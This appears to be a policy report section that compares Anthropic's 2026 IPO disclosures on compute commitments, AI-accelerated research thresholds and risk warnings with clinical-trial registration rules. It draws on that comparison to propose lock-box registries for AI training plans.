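Anthropic's share sale shows how much a frontier developer discloses under these rules. The company confidentially submitted a draft to the SEC on 1 June and announced the submission at the time (Anthropic, 2026). Officials could therefore examine the draft for almost five months before rivals saw any version of it. Four public versions followed in just over three weeks.

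| Date in 2026 | Document | What competitors could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Confidential draft | That a draft existed |
| 26 October | First public version | Large computing deals by supplier; a warning that Anthropic might notice faster research only afterwards |
| 2 November | Amendment 1 | Total commitments; that Anthropic had missed such a speed-up before and might soon reach a safety threshold |
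| 10 November | Amendment 2 | That it had reached the threshold |
| 17 November | Amendment 3 | The number of shares and a price range of $70 to $78 |

The documents are most detailed about money. The first version put the deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft at $114.5 billion, $110 billion and $44.9 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026). It left the overall total blank. 虎嗅网 counted more than $530 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated roughly $800 billion.

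A week later Anthropic put its commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and raised its commitment to Google to $121.3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The $895.4 billion excluded a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*).

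The filing helps a competitor judge how much of this spending is firm. Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic describes when it can cancel several of the deals and when it must pay regardless of use. Either side can cancel the SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice from January and March 2027, so Anthropic may spend far less than $120.5 billion on them.

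The news about research was more sensitive because it concerned the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI that helps to double the pace of AI progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had met it. Anthropic based that judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

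Liability may explain why the wording kept changing. American courts have found warnings misleading when they describe something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 an appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, on this basis over a privacy flaw that the company had discovered but left out of its risk warnings. Once Anthropic knew that it had overlooked one speed-up in its research, a warning that it might overlook one in future could have drawn the same objection.

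Anthropic's claim in its prospectus that recursive self-improvement is near is more credible than a chief executive's post on social media, because buyers can sue over a false prospectus and the legal protection listed companies usually have for forecasts doesn't cover a first share sale. The race models assume that competitors receive true information, and a prospectus comes closer to that than most of what AI companies publish voluntarily. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) notes that sceptics may still dismiss the claim as marketing, since a prospectus also has to sell shares.

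Anthropic omitted almost everything a rival would need to measure its lead. The company didn't identify the future models, say how much faster they would make its research, or give a date. It had disclosed little more in the public version of its August risk report, which put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR read the full report and calculated from Anthropic's own figures that the factor was 1.97. The public phrase was true but too broad to show how close the speed-up was to 2. Anthropic had also redacted its forecasts for future models to avoid helping other developers, so METR couldn't pass them on.

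Competitors could learn more about Anthropic's intentions from the filing. Mowshowitz takes it to mean that "closing the loop", or AI that improves AI, is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. In *Racing to Ruin*, restraint depends on each firm believing that the other might stop, so a rival who read these passages would have less reason to stop first. But according to IT之家, Anthropic added that it doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight, and that it was considering changing its safety policy to guarantee this.

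### Risks to people who own no shares

Materiality depends on what matters to investors, who bear only part of the danger from AI. Suppose a company worth $100 billion believes there is a 1% chance that its next model will cause $1 trillion of damage to other people. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion, or 1% of the company's value. The expected damage to everyone else is $10 billion, and if the disaster happened, the company couldn't pay for most of the $1 trillion. Even a 1% chance of human extinction would lower the expected value of the shares by only 1%.

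A reasonable investor might still want to know about such a risk, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a general warning does much to satisfy securities law, which has no specific rule requiring a developer to publish a probability or its safety test results. Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays it down.

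A long risk disclosure can still focus on harm to investors rather than the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, calculates that risk warnings take up about 30% of the filing, and argues that harms appear in it only as possible costs to Anthropic. The filing mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions their loss of skills. Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" on the harm the company's products could do to everyone else.

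Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people affected by its conduct. Delaware, where it is registered, requires such companies to report periodically to shareholders on how they have served those people, but does not require them to make the report public. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe its efforts more than their results.

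Enforcement also favors investors. They can sue when a hidden fact comes out and the share price falls, but people harmed by a model can't sue under securities law for that harm. Most of these rules also don't apply to a developer that stays private, however dangerous its models are.

Legislators could still weigh probability against size, but measure size by harm to the public instead of the effect on the share price. SB 53 partly does this by defining catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of harm above its thresholds for casualties and damage. The law doesn't define "material", and a court that borrowed the meaning from *TSC* and *Basic* would have to replace the reasonable investor with someone exposed to the danger.

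## Clinical trial registration as a precedent

The rules for clinical trials are in some ways a better guide to laws about dangerous AI than securities law is, because they protect the people who take a company's drugs, including trial volunteers, rather than the people who buy its shares. They also led to a direct argument about when companies should disclose information. In 2005, drug companies agreed to describe their trials in advance but wanted registries to hide the details that competitors would most want.

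### Why researchers register trials before they start

A company that doesn't have to say in advance what it is testing can mislead doctors by hiding a failed trial, or by measuring many outcomes and reporting only those that look good. If a drug does nothing and its maker measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

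A public entry made before the first patient enrols doesn't stop a company from hiding a trial or switching the outcome it reports, but it lets other researchers catch both. They can see that the trial took place and compare the planned outcome with the reported one. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared results in the American registry with leading journals' articles on the same late-stage trials. It found at least one discrepancy in 74% of cases, though this doesn't show how many were serious.

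In 1997, Congress first required companies to register some trials, mainly of drugs for serious diseases, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Pressure for a broader duty grew in 2004, after the public learned that data on the harms of certain antidepressants in children had not been disclosed. New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, as Krleža-Jerić (2005) recounts in *Clinical Trial Registration*. The same year, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because of its effects on the heart. According to *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022), Merck had found a higher risk of heart attacks years earlier but withheld the findings because it feared an unfavourable comparison with Pfizer's Celebrex.

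Medical journals then did more than Congress to make registration normal. From 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors required researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient if they wanted to publish it in a member journal. Registrations rose from about 30 a week to 220, according to *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues. In 2007 the editors wrote, "Three years ago, trials registration was the exception; now it is the rule" (quoted in *Registering transparency*).

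### Five fields and a lock-box

In April 2005 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought companies, editors and registries together to agree on what an entry should contain. They settled on 20 fields. The companies accepted immediate publication of 15, such as the disease, who could take part and whether the trial was still recruiting. They considered the other five commercially sensitive in some trials:

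- the official scientific title
- the intervention, usually a drug
- the target number of participants
- the primary outcome, which is the main thing the trial measures
- the key secondary outcomes

A competitor who read all five would know which drug the company was testing and what it hoped the drug would do. The competitor could also guess from the number of participants how large an effect the company expected, because detecting an effect half the size takes roughly four times as many people.

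The companies proposed to put these five fields in escrow, in an electronic store that the public couldn't open, or could open only after a delay. Journal editors could see them when they assessed a paper about the trial.

GlaxoSmithKline's Ronald Krall and Frank Rockhold argued that immediate disclosure could "jeopardize the competitive investment" behind new medicines. Companies worried most about early, exploratory trials and said the other 15 fields were enough for patients looking for a trial to join. Rockhold and Krall (2006), in *Clinical Trials Registration*, also denied that their industry was reluctant to be open. GlaxoSmithKline had launched a public register of trial results in 2004, and it already held more than 2,000 records. But the register covered medicines already on the market, where a company has less to hide from competitors.

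Krleža-Jerić objected that nobody could understand a trial from the fields that remained public, and gave the example of an imaginary breast cancer study whose entry omitted the treatment and the outcomes to be measured. Secrecy could also lead teams to duplicate work and expose volunteers to a drug that another team already knew was harmful. The proposal left open who would approve a company's reasons for secrecy and decide when to release the withheld information. Some companies were already leaving fields in ClinicalTrials.gov blank or filling them with meaningless text.

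The version that relied on journal editors had a more basic flaw, because editors would open the box only when a company submitted a paper, and a company that wanted to hide a failed trial wouldn't submit one.

Researchers also disagreed about whether to delay disclosure of the five fields. In a survey reported in *Do trialists endorse clinical trial registration?*, 53% opposed a delay and 31% supported one. Most of the supporters wanted the fields made public when the trial ended or when regulators approved the treatment.

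On 19 May 2006 the WHO rejected delayed disclosure of any of the 20 registration fields. Fleck reports in *No delayed disclosure for registration of clinical trials* that the WHO concluded immediate disclosure before recruitment was the only way to ensure transparency and meet ethical duties to participants. The WHO couldn't compel anyone to register, but the journal editors had endorsed its 20 fields and could refuse to publish unregistered trials. The WHO's newer guidance also says researchers should publish the protocol and results within a year of a trial's end, even if they stopped it early, according to the campaign group TranspariMED.

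### American and European rules

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Within 21 days of enrolling the first participant | Before the trial starts, as part of the application to run it |
| Results | Normally within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome | Normally a summary within a year of the trial's end |
| Permitted delay | Up to two more years if the company is seeking approval for a new product or use | At first up to seven years for some documents; mostly abolished in June 2024 |
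| Early safety trials (phase I) | Exempt | Covered, with less published |

The American rules come from the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. They exempt observational studies, trials of behavioural treatments and phase I drug trials, so they cover a minority of the more than 500,000 studies in the registry, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

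Congress also adopted a lock-box for trials of new medical devices, a year after the WHO had rejected one. Sponsors must register these trials on the usual schedule, but the registry doesn't post an entry until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or approved the device, unless the sponsor agrees to earlier posting. Entries for drug trials aren't delayed this way. Under the original law, the entry for a device that never reached the market could stay unpublished permanently.

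The 2007 law had a similar gap for drugs. If the FDA never approved a drug, its maker didn't have to publish the results, so many of the failures that registration was meant to expose could stay hidden. A later rule closed this gap for trials that finished on or after 18 January 2017. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that a federal court extended the reporting duty to older trials in February 2020.

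The EU began with longer delays when its current trial regulation took effect in January 2022. A company could defer publication of some documents for up to seven years for phase I trials, five years for phases II and III, and one year for trials of approved drugs. *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* explains that officials chose five years because it was half the average time to develop a medicine. Companies had argued that phase I reports reveal their strategy, and that publication could count as "prior art", public knowledge that prevents a later patent. National authorities could make a company choose a different category or a shorter delay.

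The European Medicines Agency removed most of these deferrals for drug trials in June 2024, less than two and a half years after they began. Companies now protect secrets mainly by redacting documents before publication, as developers do under California's SB 53.

### How many companies comply

| Trials examined | Share with results |
|---|---|
| 5,600 trials, two years after they ended (2011 analysis cited by Kao) | 22% |
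| Trials due under the 2017 rule, by the one-year deadline (DeVito and colleagues) | 40.9% |
| The same trials, at any time | 63.8% |
| Companies' phase II trials that ended in 2010–2016, within two years (Cunningham and colleagues) | 68% |
| Companies' phase II trials that ended in 2017–2019, within two years (Cunningham and colleagues) | 78% |
| Overdue trials very likely covered by the law, 2026 (FDA) | 70.4% |

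These figures count different trials in different ways, so they don't form a trend. The most careful check of the legal deadline is *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020). It found that 1,722 of 4,209 trials with results due had met the deadline, and that compliance wasn't improving, which it attributed to weak enforcement.

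The latest official figure is only a little better. The FDA (2026) found that no results had been submitted for 29.6% of the studies very likely covered by the law. On 30 March 2026 it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results. The agency can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, as RAPS notes in *FDA nudges sponsors researchers to publish trial results*, but the letters asked only for voluntary compliance.

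Stricter rules had some effect. Cunningham and colleagues found that after the 2017 change, the share of unsuccessful phase II trials with results reported within two years rose from 60% to 75%, while the share for successful trials rose from 85% to 92%. Many of the unsuccessful results appeared at or just after the one-year deadline, so companies seem to have withheld bad news for as long as the law allowed.

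Kao found that, in trials that began between 2007 and 2019, drug companies became 13% less likely to report their results when the FDA approved an important rival drug for the same disease. Clinical Insider's *Competition shapes how sponsors comply with trial disclosure rules* (2025) describes a later study, which found that competition made companies report sooner but also change their trials' stated objectives more. The two studies disagree about speed, but both suggest that companies under pressure from rivals give the public less reliable information.

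### What rivals did with the news

*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) examined how companies react when a competitor's drug fails. The study followed 10,639 phase II projects from 1997 to 2014 and compared those whose competitors had just failed with similar projects whose competitors had not. On average, a company abandoned about 1.2% of its projects each quarter. In the six months after a rival's drug failed, that rate rose by 109% if the drug had targeted the same disease through the same biological mechanism, and by 17% if it had used the same mechanism for a different disease. The rate did not change significantly if the drug had targeted the same disease through a different mechanism.

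When a rival's drug fails, a company may gain market share, but it also learns that a technology they share may not work. The second effect was stronger in Krieger's data. After Incyte's cancer drug epacadostat failed in 2018, for example, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug, and Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own. Most of the failure news in the data came from press releases and company filings, so the study shows that companies learn from rivals' failures, but not that they learn about them from registries.

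Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, tried to isolate the effect of the 2007 law by comparing diseases where companies dominated the trials with diseases where academic researchers ran many of them. The law should have changed least in the second group, because the journal editors' policy had already led academics to reveal more about their trials. Across 6,537 projects from 2002 to 2012, a one-standard-deviation increase in companies' share of trials went with a 4.9% rise in the rate at which companies suspended projects after the law. The average rate was 11%, so the rise was only about half a percentage point a year. Companies also started 6.5% fewer new phase II and III projects.

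The finding most relevant to AI is about how much detail is disclosed. Before 2007, companies usually knew that a rival had started or stopped a trial but not the details. When rivals suspended projects in the same disease, a company became less likely to suspend its own, presumably because it saw a chance to win the market. After the law, companies became more likely to suspend their projects in response, mainly those with weaker records. If Hsu and colleagues are right, learning only that a rival had stopped encouraged companies to continue, while learning the details led some to stop.

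The law's direct effect on what rivals knew about failures was smaller than Hsu and colleagues' explanation implies. Until 2017, the law didn't require results for drugs that the FDA never approved, which included most failures. Some companies may have posted them anyway, and Hsu and colleagues put the submission rate for detailed results at about 70% after the law. They also checked that the 2008 financial crisis didn't explain the suspensions.

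Companies may also slow down while they wait for a rival's results. Cunningham and colleagues found signs that they did so after 2017. The median phase II trial lengthened from about 700 days to about 900, and the share of phase I trials that companies followed with another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to below 50%. Krieger, however, assumed that companies wouldn't wait, because their patents would be running out in the meantime.

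Their model shows why waiting can be more profitable. Suppose a trial costs $20 million and has a 30% chance of producing a drug worth $100 million. Starting now then brings an expected profit of $10 million. A rival is about to test a similar drug. There is an 80% chance that the two drugs must succeed or fail together, and otherwise their results are independent. Waiting for the rival to finish reduces the value of any profit by 20%.

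If the company will never see the rival's results, waiting is worth only $8 million, so it starts now. If it is certain to see them, waiting is worth almost $16 million, because it can give up if the rival fails, and if the rival succeeds, its own chance of success rises from 30% to 86%. Waiting becomes the better choice when the chance of seeing the results passes about 26%. But the rival can make the same calculation, and if both wait, neither learns anything.

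A comparison of trials before and after 2017 can't rule out other causes, such as rising costs. The slowdown remained when the researchers excluded everything after March 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain it. Better evidence of waiting for other trials' results is that, after the new rule, trials slowed most where many related trials had finished but not yet reported.

### Did investment fall?

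Drug companies did invest less in some projects, but probably not because rivals exploited the plans in registry entries, as the companies had feared in 2005. These studies mostly measure how companies reacted to rivals' *results*, and the clearest reaction was to abandon projects that looked likely to fail. None of the studies isolates the effect of publishing the five disputed fields, so that fear remains largely untested.

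Krieger estimates that without learning from rivals' failures, companies would have run phase II trials for another 1,683 project-quarters, an increase of 3.7%. Those extra quarters would have cost more than $2 billion, and redirecting that money was probably a gain. Hsu and colleagues found that after the 2007 law, the companies most affected matched their research spending more closely to their opportunities, and their drugs caused fewer serious adverse events. But a project that looked unpromising to its owner might still have helped patients. Hsu and colleagues also estimate that 7.6 million years of healthy life could have been saved if diseases where drug development grew slowly had received as much investment as those where it grew fast.

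A regulator who wants to slow an AI race might welcome the waiting that Cunningham and colleagues found. But that waiting depends on companies losing little by coming second, and many AI developers seem to believe they would lose a lot. News that a drug harmed volunteers also warns anyone with a similar drug, whereas news of a model's dangerous ability can encourage rivals by showing that the method works. Details of a failed training run could also speed rivals up by sparing them the same mistake.

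### What AI laws could borrow

A trial has a written protocol, a target number of participants and a planned final measurement. The FDA's later decision provides another fixed date. An AI developer, by contrast, may extend a training run, restart it or add months of reinforcement learning, so it may not know at the start when it will finish or what it will release. An AI registry could account for this by recording every change. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps a dated log of amendments, which Cunningham and colleagues used to count the hospitals taking part in each trial month by month.

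The precedent is harder to apply to AI because AI developers have weaker legal protection than drug companies. A company usually patents a drug before testing it on people, and the FDA typically gives a newly approved drug at least five years of exclusivity, so a competitor who reads the registry can't simply sell the same product. AI developers rely mostly on trade secrets, which lose their protection once they become public. The drug companies' 2005 argument that disclosure helps competitors is therefore stronger when AI companies make it, at least for information about training methods.

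A regulator could use a lock-box without including those methods. Before training, a developer would deposit the planned compute, the dangerous abilities it will test for, the threshold score for each, and the safeguards it will apply if the model reaches that score. Suppose the developer sets the threshold for cyberattacks at 80%, the model scores 82%, and the developer raises the threshold to 90% before release. Under SB 53, which lets developers set their own thresholds, outsiders might never learn of a change made before publication, but with a lock-box they would see it when the entry was unsealed.

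The history of trial registration suggests three conditions for such a box. The law should fix the opening date, because developers and regulators would otherwise argue about it case by case. The box should also open after a set period even if the developer never releases the model. Otherwise, a system used only inside the company would stay hidden, as unapproved medical devices could. Finally, someone needs the power to withhold something the developer wants if it doesn't make its entry on time. Journal editors could refuse publication, but an AI company doesn't need a journal to sell its model, so a regulator would probably have to make a timely entry a condition of release.

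A developer that didn't trust a government office to keep the document secret could instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that reveals nothing about it but no longer matches if anyone changes a word. The developer would keep the document and produce it on the opening date. However, it could submit hashes of ten different plans and later reveal only the most flattering one, much as a drug company could choose among 20 outcomes. To prevent this, the registry would have to allow only one entry for each training run and record amendments in order.

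A regulator can keep reports confidential and still publish who is late in filing them. DeVito and colleagues could measure compliance because trial entries were public and had known deadlines, and they maintain a tracker that names each sponsor with overdue results. California publishes no comparable list for its confidential reports on internal use. It could name developers whose summaries were overdue without revealing their contents, although rivals would still learn that those developers had an assessment to report.
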